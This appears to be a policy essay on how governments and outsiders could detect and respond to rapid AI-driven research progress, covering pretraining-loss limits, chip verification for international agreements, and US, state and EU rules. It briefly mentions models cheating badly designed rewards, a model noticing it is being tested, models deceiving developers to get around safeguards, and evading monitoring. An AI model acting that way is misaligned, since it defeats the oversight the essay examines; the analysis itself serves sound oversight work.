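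People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

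### Would loss work as a shared measure?

Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects a wide range of abilities and, unlike ordinary tests, does not hit a ceiling. It is also available before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give a company some warning of what a finished model might do.

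Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and forecasting but sees problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. The table lists the losses of five OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
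| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

A company could also easily make its loss look worse. It could change the last phase of pretraining, add a second training objective, or train on text less like the test's format. Reinforcement learning might then produce an equally good product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so nobody outside would notice. A company could lower a capability score only by selling a worse model or lying about the score.

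Finally, limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated alignment tests. This evidence is preliminary because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

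Most of these objections concern limits. Outsiders can use loss as a warning sign even if they can't compare companies, because most of the information is in how one company's loss changes over time. A company with no limit to avoid has little reason to make its models look weak, though it may want to make them look strong to impress investors.

### What else could companies record?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. Several come from records that companies already keep. The table's third column is an assessment of how each could mislead.

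| Measure | What could change as AI takes over research | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Spending shifts from salaries to compute | Book customer computing as research, or the reverse |
| Number of researchers | Growth slows or reverses while output rises | Move staff to contractors or change job titles |
| Division of compute | More chips run AI researchers | Relabel internal use |
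| Researchers' use of time | Less coding, more checking of AI's work | Choose convenient categories, or rely on memory |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains rise | Change the wording or select who answers |
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Scores approach those of experts | Test an older model or give it too little compute |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | People approve fewer important steps | Count a quick human signature as a decision |

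One measure is not enough, because capital's share of research spending can rise with or without automation. Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on people. If AI let it halve its spending on staff, capital's share would rise to 80%. The share would rise by the same amount if the company kept all its staff and doubled its spending on compute, as AI companies have often done without automating anything. Counting the researchers would distinguish the two cases.

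Data on how researchers spend their time would help with the problem in Kwa's analysis. If Anthropic's staff now spend much less time coding than they used to, the eightfold increase in code must come from a very large gain per hour, and other work is probably limiting their progress. If they spend more time coding, the gain per hour is smaller. But an hour spent supervising six coding agents while reading a paper is hard to classify, and the categories might need to change as the work changes.

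Randomized trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without, would be more convincing than surveys, but they are becoming impractical. METR found that developers' preference for working with AI had grown strong enough to prevent such a trial.

Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders begin with staff numbers and how companies divide their compute, both of which can be partly estimated from public sources. They propose that companies share sensitive figures only with auditors or selected officials. An auditor could check spending and staff numbers against payrolls and cloud providers' invoices. To check how researchers spend their days, an auditor would need access to their calendars and computer logs, and to the researchers themselves.

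## Can an agreement to limit AI be verified if software keeps improving?

An auditor let into a company can inspect its payroll, invoices and staff calendars, but rival governments that agreed to limit AI would need checks that work even when one of them is cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that governments may refuse to hold back unless they can confirm that the others are doing the same.

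Most proposals for verifying an agreement to limit AI start with chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, only a few firms can make them, and they usually stand in large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. Inspectors can count chips and work out how much calculation they could do in a year. Ideas are harder to track, because a researcher can memorise a better training method and carry it across a border. Whoever learns the method will need fewer chips to train the same model. A stock of undeclared chips that was too small to matter when governments signed an agreement could therefore become dangerous later, even if nobody added to it.

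### What inspectors would have to do

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and monitoring the ones they know about.

Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. They would stop production at any factory whose chips they couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think the small number of suppliers makes tracking feasible, and that governments could halt all production as a last resort. The scale of chip smuggling under American export controls suggests that tracking would be harder in practice.

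If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. They might still miss sites below the detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or larger sites that were disguised. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include no measures for finding hidden chips.

Monitoring means making sure that declared chips do only permitted work. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar at nuclear facilities, where it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). AI chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so one idea is for inspectors to require slow cables between them. The data center could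 then still serve customers but could not train a large model. If no method gave enough certainty, inspectors could cut the power.

Tracking and monitoring chips should keep working even if a violation needs fewer of them, because inspectors check each chip separately. It would cost more, though, because more people would be able to break the rules. Finding hidden chips would itself become harder because small sites look like ordinary buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which would matter if training dangerous models ever took little enough computing power to be done on them.

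### Which checks are ready?

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of checks for sites that use thousands of AI chips for months at a time. They think that any one layer could be enough to verify compliance if governments built it fully, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it would do | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
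| Security features in chips | Record traces of what each chip has run | Simple versions are common, but a hostile government could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers still have to develop suitable devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers to rerun some of the work |
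| Whistleblower programs | Protect and encourage staff who report violations | Governments could start now, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Well-established, but some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

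Governments could start using the people-based layers almost immediately, but nobody can predict how many staff would come forward or how many would lie. The equipment could provide firmer evidence but needs more work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a simple power meter could detect most large training runs at a declared site and make them expensive to disguise.

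Astral Codex Ten expects suitable monitoring technology to take one or two years. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for chips that could resist a capable government. The cost seems modest by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data center. But this equipment would go into sites governments had declared, so it couldn't reveal a hidden one.

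### How better software shrinks a violation

Suppose that training a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that software efficiency grows by the same factor every year. Then:

- Chips needed after *t* years = 100,000 / (yearly gain)^*t*
- Years until the project fits into an undetectable site = log(chips needed today / detection limit) / log(yearly gain)

If the detection limit is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the project has to shrink tenfold to reach it. This takes 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year, or one year if efficiency rises tenfold a year.

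| H100-equivalents needed | If efficiency triples each year | If it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Today | Today |
| 10,000 (the detection limit) | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 16 (the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored) | 8 years | 3.8 years |

Published estimates of the real rate differ by more than the two columns do. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, from a 2024 study. The estimates Tadepalli compared in 2026 go as low as 9% a year. The tenfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues cited in July 2026, is probably the better guide for an agreement, because it counts improvements at every stage of development and someone training a forbidden model could use all of them.

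Software progress may also have sped up since then. By one outside estimate, Anthropic's pace of progress has recently about doubled. If better software caused all of that acceleration, the yearly gain from software would have risen from threefold to ninefold. Negotiators would need the companies' own figures to know, updated every few months.

The table may be too pessimistic, because most past improvements in efficiency helped large models much more than small ones, so a small hidden site might gain less from new methods than a large legal one. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would cut the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example to about 14,000 at once, with no gradual trend for inspectors to notice. If a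 software-only takeoff made training a thousand times as efficient, the forbidden project would need only 100 H100-equivalents.

The same formula shows how fast software could improve with an agreement still verifiable. The project in the example would stay above the detection limit for ten years if efficiency grew by no more than 26% a year, or for twenty years if it grew by no more than 12%.

### Where should the limit be?

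Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in four proposals from 2025: the one by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table shows how long a site at the detection limit would take to reach each ban's threshold if its chips ran at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

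| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Time to reach the ban with 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 calculations | 10^24 | About a day |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 3.2 years |

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations, so a ban at 10^27 would have allowed them, although some might have needed a licence. A ban at 10^24 would probably have stopped most of them.

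The two proposals with the higher threshold for banning runs also limit how fast a cluster of chips may calculate. Miotti and colleagues set this limit at 10^19 operations per second, the peak speed of about 5,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a run that never paused would take more than three years to reach 10^27 calculations, so the speed limit would matter more in practice than the ban on large runs.

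A lower limit on training compute stays effective for longer, because software must improve more before a given model can be trained within it. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^27 calculations to train today will take 10^24 in 6.3 years. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, that will take three years. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the training compute of leading models in 2025, partly to leave room for such progress.

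But lowering the ban's compute threshold would not stop hidden sites, whose owners would ignore it. The risk from those sites depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 calculations in about four months, so a site near the detection limit could manage a final training run as large as those behind many leading models. Its owners would also need knowledge of the latest methods and more compute for experiments, training data and reinforcement learning. These requirements may protect an agreement better than the size of the final run does.

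### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. They argue that no limit on chips could last that long if research continued. By their figures, a cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody would be required to declare, would take about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24. It could therefore do about 5 × 10^23 in one year. If software improved tenfold each year, then after two years the same number of calculations would achieve as much as 5 × 10^25 do now.

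Their draft treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, alternatives to machine learning, and faster or more efficient chips. It covers more efficient chips partly because they draw less power, which makes a data center easier to hide. Research on particular uses, such as medicine or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. A technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to supervise, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

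The treaty would check these restrictions mainly through people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers live and work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to what the treaty bans. Confidentiality agreements could not stop whistleblowers from reporting a violation, and they and their families could get asylum. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor researchers' employment, and Scher is the lead author of both.

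Inspectors would also read the code of every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations and allow only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This is one of the treaty's better ideas, because inspectors would look for the results of secret research where they already have access. They would miss a method used only at a hidden site.

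Inspectors could have to watch anywhere from a few hundred people to millions, depending on whom they count. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments dealt with a similar problem with Soviet weapons scientists. From 1994, an international center in Russia and its neighbors gave these scientists peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge.

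A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would still give the other side some evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

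### Letting compute grow and opening the research

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* takes almost the opposite approach to hardware. The United States and China would keep building data centers, let each other's auditors into them and hold back progress in algorithms. In an online discussion, a contributor who appears to have helped write the plan explained that this is because algorithms spread to covert projects, whereas compute doesn't. If legal projects stay ahead because they have far more chips, a covert project can't catch up by copying their methods.

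Companies would also have to open nearly all their research to the public. According to a METR staff member's review of the plan on the blog Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see the same training code and model designs as a company's own researchers, and could run the same experiments. Model weights, customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret. Governments would review the research and agree to ban whatever worried them.

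Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that the plan piles up "dry tinder", an enormous stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to the held-back research if the agreement broke down. Such a breakdown is plausible. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project suggests working out a version that mainly limits compute, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce. One contributor to the discussion guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could provide 15 to 30 extra years on their own.

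That guess depends on how much a shortage of chips would slow software research. The AI Futures Project's best estimate is that a takeoff would be six times slower with a tenth of the research compute (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8 times). Forethought cites interviews in which researchers expected to slow down by only about 40%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a company whose researchers are AI systems would lose workers as well as experiments if it lost chips. But if the interviews are closer to the truth, most software progress would continue under a limit on compute.

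### Limits on what models can do

A limit on capability would not become outdated as software improved. For example, a ban on models that can replace a human AI researcher would apply whether the developer used 100,000 chips or 100. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability limit, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed a capability limit, the model already exists, and someone could steal or misuse it.

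Inspectors could reduce this problem by testing models during training. Under the draft treaty, they could ask for copies of a partly trained model and pause the run if its abilities worried them. Pretraining loss, the shared measure that Pachocki proposed, could also give an early indication of a model's abilities, though it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. Plan A relies more heavily on capability limits, with both countries setting a ceiling on what their models can do and raising it at the same time and rate.

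Inspectors would need to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer used. Several of the layers that Baker and colleagues describe could help by linking a model to the data, code and chips that produced it. Even a correct score might not be enough, because a test can miss the ability that worries governments. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know exists, so capability limits would still require a search for hidden chips.

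### Would open research help a secret project?

In the AI Futures Project's discussion of its scenario, one commenter argued that open research could be fatal because researchers might discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The commenter would let only people with security clearances work on advanced AI and would make it a crime to spread what they learned, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar since the Second World War. The commenter thinks AI would have advanced more slowly if companies had kept secret discoveries like the transformer, which Google freely published.

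A defender of the plan replied that it does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another contributor doubted that secrecy would stop the most likely cheats. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the commenter proposed, any breakthrough would become known to both governments, which are best able to run a large covert project. The commenter answered that the main benefit was delay, and that any delay was worth having.

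The AI Futures Project accepts that openness would let more algorithmic progress leak. It very roughly guesses that about two-thirds would leak under its preferred rules, compared with about 14% if researchers lived at sealed sites and could not communicate with anyone outside. It still prefers openness because it fears badly informed regulation more than covert projects. It also wants to know whether governments could steer researchers toward methods that work only at a large scale, which would be of little use to a small hidden site.

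How convincing this is depends on the danger an agreement is meant to prevent. If governments mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, a covert project with 1% of the world's chips and the same algorithms as everyone else poses little threat. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it. Having a hundred times as many chips in legal projects would not remove that danger, because a leaked method could still enable the covert project to build a dangerous model.

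### Can anyone check a ban on research?

Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to look for a new approach to AI. But they expect a determined intelligence agency to notice larger efforts, and they think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They reasonably argue that a ban on funding and publishing such work would therefore slow progress even if some people ignored it. In the example, cutting the yearly gain from tenfold to threefold would add about a year before the project fits into an undetectable site, and cutting it to 26% would add nine years. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, and there is little evidence on whether a ban could slow progress that much.

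Open research would make rules much easier to check at participating companies. Planned Obsolescence argues that outsiders could see for themselves whether a company was following a rule, and that researchers at competing companies would have the knowledge and motive to point out violations. METR had nothing like this access when it prepared a recent report on the risks at AI companies. Its staff had to decide in advance what to ask, lawyers and press officers reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had learned. A friend of the blog's author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

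The author doubts that governments will achieve full openness, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A weaker system of outside audits is more likely. METR is trying to develop one, partly by placing its own staff inside companies.

Interviews and whistleblower programs will become less useful if AI does more of the research, because a secret project would then involve fewer people who could reveal it. Inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, they didn't think existing models could advance AI research substantially. That judgment is now out of date, as an internal Claude model's work on 3-SAT shows. A data center with slow cables between its chips could not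 train a large model, but it could still run AI models that looked for training methods a small hidden site could use.

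## Could governments learn of a takeoff and respond in time?

A government can detect a takeoff more easily at home than in a rival country, because it can order its own companies to report their progress and let inspectors in. But officials still have to notice that something has changed, confirm it, decide what to do and make companies comply. A takeoff that lasts months could be over before they finish.

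### How much progress fits into each delay?

METR's time horizons offer a rough way to compare these delays with the pace of AI:

- Response time = noticing + confirming + deciding + enforcing
- Growth in time horizons during the response = 2^(response time / doubling time)

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in the US Congress and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can finish, currently double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in 18 months, and the best public models would go from finishing 27-hour tasks to finishing tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

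The table sets this delay beside examples of the other three.

| Step | Example | Delay | Rise in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Quarterly summaries that companies send California about risks from internal use | Up to 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| Confirming | Access to a model that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for evaluators | 20 business days | 1.2-fold |
| Deciding | The FRONTIER Act, from its introduction on July 23 to December 5, 2026 | 4.4 months so far | 2.3-fold |
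| Enforcing | Most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | 32-fold |

A government that went through all four steps in turn would need about 26 months, during which time horizons would rise about 160-fold. The examples come from different laws, so the total is not a forecast. But more than two-thirds of the time passes after the decision, and a government can complete that part before any warning arrives. If the law were already in force and officials took a month to decide, the whole response would take about five months, during which time horizons would rise 2.6-fold.

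Five months could still be too long for a software-only takeoff. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, software became a thousand times as efficient in a little over six months, and about a hundred times as efficient within the first five. In a full-stack takeoff, five months would pass before even the fastest-built large data center opened. Even 26 months is less than a leading-edge fab usually takes to build, though officials would have to recognise the first site work as a warning sign.

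Officials who relied on public tests could take far longer than three months to notice a takeoff. In an earlier example, where the speed of progress doubled, the change took about nine months to stand out from the old trend.

The time governments take to decide is the hardest delay to predict. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill, which is fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* later listed it as pending in a House committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

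### What the arithmetic leaves out

A 32-fold longer time horizon doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous, or research 32 times as fast. Kwa estimated that AI had made research at Anthropic only about 1.7 times as fast. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but it would shorten in a takeoff and lengthen if a shortage of compute slowed progress.

Some delays overlap, since companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect, and officials can draft an order while evaluators are still testing. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress could draw political attention, and that AI forecasting tools might help institutions adapt. But they doubt human institutions will speed up as much as AI does.

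A lack of money and staff can also delay a new agency. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, notes that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. The bill introduced in July created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but left out those provisions. The existing federal body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had recently lost senior staff. Without engineers, the new office could open on schedule and receive reports but would be unable to check them.

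### Which rules reveal unreleased models?

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and is written for staff at AI companies. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law, which resembles California's. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the accord's first deadlines.

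| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | What it requires | Recipient and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services: usually 15 days for incidents, every three months for summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Incident reports and a published safety framework | State authorities: 72 hours for incidents |
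| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits | Every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Incident reports and outside evaluations | European AI Office: 2 to 15 days for incidents |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Companies must hire auditors by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 |
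| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Pending in the House; Trahan has since put forward a revised bill | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and outside verification | Commerce Department: 72 hours, three months and six months respectively |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Approval of advanced models | Commerce Department, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, released December 2 | Incident reports and tests by government evaluators | Commerce Department, with tests before internal or external use; mostly from 18 months |

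Short deadlines for incident reports would do little to reveal a takeoff, because neither SB 53 nor the EU lists rapid progress as an incident. Under SB 53, incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. The EU's list covers disrupted infrastructure, serious security breaches, deaths and other serious harm. A company whose AI made research ten times as fast without hurting anyone or evading controls would have no incident to report, whether the deadline was 15 days or 72 hours.

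California's quarterly summaries come closer, because they cover models that a company uses only internally. But they summarise the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company could judge a model safe without disclosing how much of its research the model was doing. If the summaries also had to include a few measures of research automation and progress, such as the division of compute or the growth in capability scores, officials could see an acceleration even if it had caused no harm.

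The public would see less than officials. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the state may share them with its legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It is harder to check what companies leave out. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions.

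### Rules that miss efficient models

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10^26 or more calculations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. The law's reporting duty concerns "frontier models", so a company covered because of one large model may not have to report an incident with a smaller but more capable one. The EU's limit of 10^25 covers more models, though some of the Claude models may fall below even that.

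Better software would widen this gap. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets its limit at 10^26 calculations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Regulators would have to review the limit at least every two years but could only raise it. If software efficiency rose tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 10^24 two years later. A full-stack takeoff would probably involve training runs far above the limit, so the rule would work best for the kind of takeoff outsiders can already see.

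A model's public release is another poor trigger. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that rules tied to public deployment miss the risks of automated research, because companies use their models internally first. The EU code recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before its release. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers might therefore have no release date from which to count back the 20 days.

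The three federal proposals differ most on this point. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. That requirement would not cover a model the company never sought to release. The July FRONTIER text asks for summaries of risks from internal use and extends outside verification to them. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff could use them.

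The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities, or the inputs to its research, may grow. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act is the only one of the three proposals aimed directly at a software-only takeoff. Its timetable is a problem, because the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a dangerous model, but for up to 18 months might have few government evaluators to advise when to use them.

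Sponsors could fix this without changing the rest of the bill, for example by starting confidential reports and evaluators' access within weeks and leaving detailed safety standards for later. They have some room to do so, since one sponsor, Don Beyer, said in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that they were still seeking comments from experts.

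### What could an emergency order do?

Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of risk. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

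Such an order could stop a company quickly, but the legal test doesn't fit a takeoff well. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An official who knew only that AI research was going five times as fast would have to predict which of these would follow.

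Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would have set a higher bar. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Court review protects companies from arbitrary orders, but having to prove imminent harm to a judge would add another round of confirmation to an already slow response.

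### Evaluators inside companies

Someone has to give the government evidence for an order, and people inside a company can see a software-only takeoff long before anyone outside. In a letter to senators that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition said that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. The coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits and for tests before models are used, whether internally or externally.

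Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called for a law that would put "truly independent monitors" inside every leading AI company. The legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would place evaluators inside labs.

An evaluator working full-time inside an AI company could notice within days that staff had stopped writing code or that an internal model had overtaken the public one. The evaluator's contract would determine whether the government found out. METR had to withhold most of its best evidence about Anthropic from the public. Giving evaluators a legal right to share such evidence with cleared officials would help a government more than a faster test would.

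Evaluators could also come to depend on the companies they watch. If a company can choose its evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees or refuse to renew the contract, a cautious evaluator may not raise doubtful cases. To prevent this, the July FRONTIER text provides for licensing verifiers and requires them to disclose their funding and describe any limits on their access. Government evaluators would face less commercial pressure but might be hard to recruit at government salaries.

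### What auditors can catch

Most audits in these laws and bills check whether a company keeps its own promises. Under the July FRONTIER text, an auditor would compare a company's conduct with its published safety framework, and the company could forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. If the framework sets no limit on research automation, the auditor has no standard for judging it.

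Yearly audits are also slow compared with AI progress, since time horizons rise tenfold in a year at the current pace. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. California had planned to require them from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

FRONTIER's licensed verifiers would check compliance, judge whether the very largest developers were managing catastrophic risk well enough, and report at least every six months. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But licensing rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and a developer could wait up to a year after the first licence before hiring a verifier. The verifier's first report might therefore arrive two years after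 passage, when time horizons would be about 100 times as long.

The White House accord could put auditors in place much sooner. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until December 31 to hire them. Since the accord is voluntary, how much warning it provides depends on what the companies let their auditors see and whether the auditors are allowed to report worrying findings directly to the government.

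For a full-stack takeoff, auditors would mostly confirm what permits and company accounts had already suggested. They could also find out what a building is for, which satellites can't show.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

SB 53 protects California employees who assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Other employees in the state are protected when they report a violation of the law. Large developers must also have a channel for anonymous internal reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In the EU, employees gained enforceable protection under the AI Act in August 2026, and the European AI Office has an online tool for their reports.

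California's law might not protect a researcher who reports only that progress has become very fast, because rapid progress breaks no rule and the danger from it may not be specific yet. ARI objected that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. A law meant to give early warning could protect staff who report a large, undisclosed acceleration to a designated official, even if they can't name a likely victim.

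A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain staff may be about what they can share. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak, who said that talking to METR was part of the job, reported being told that the problem was how that communication was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

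Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and policies involved. Either way, other researchers may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Written rules, agreed in advance, on what staff may share with evaluators would protect both a company's secrets and researchers who do their jobs properly.

Whistleblowers can also report only what they understand, and staff may understand less of the research as AI does more of it.

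### Do staff still understand the research?

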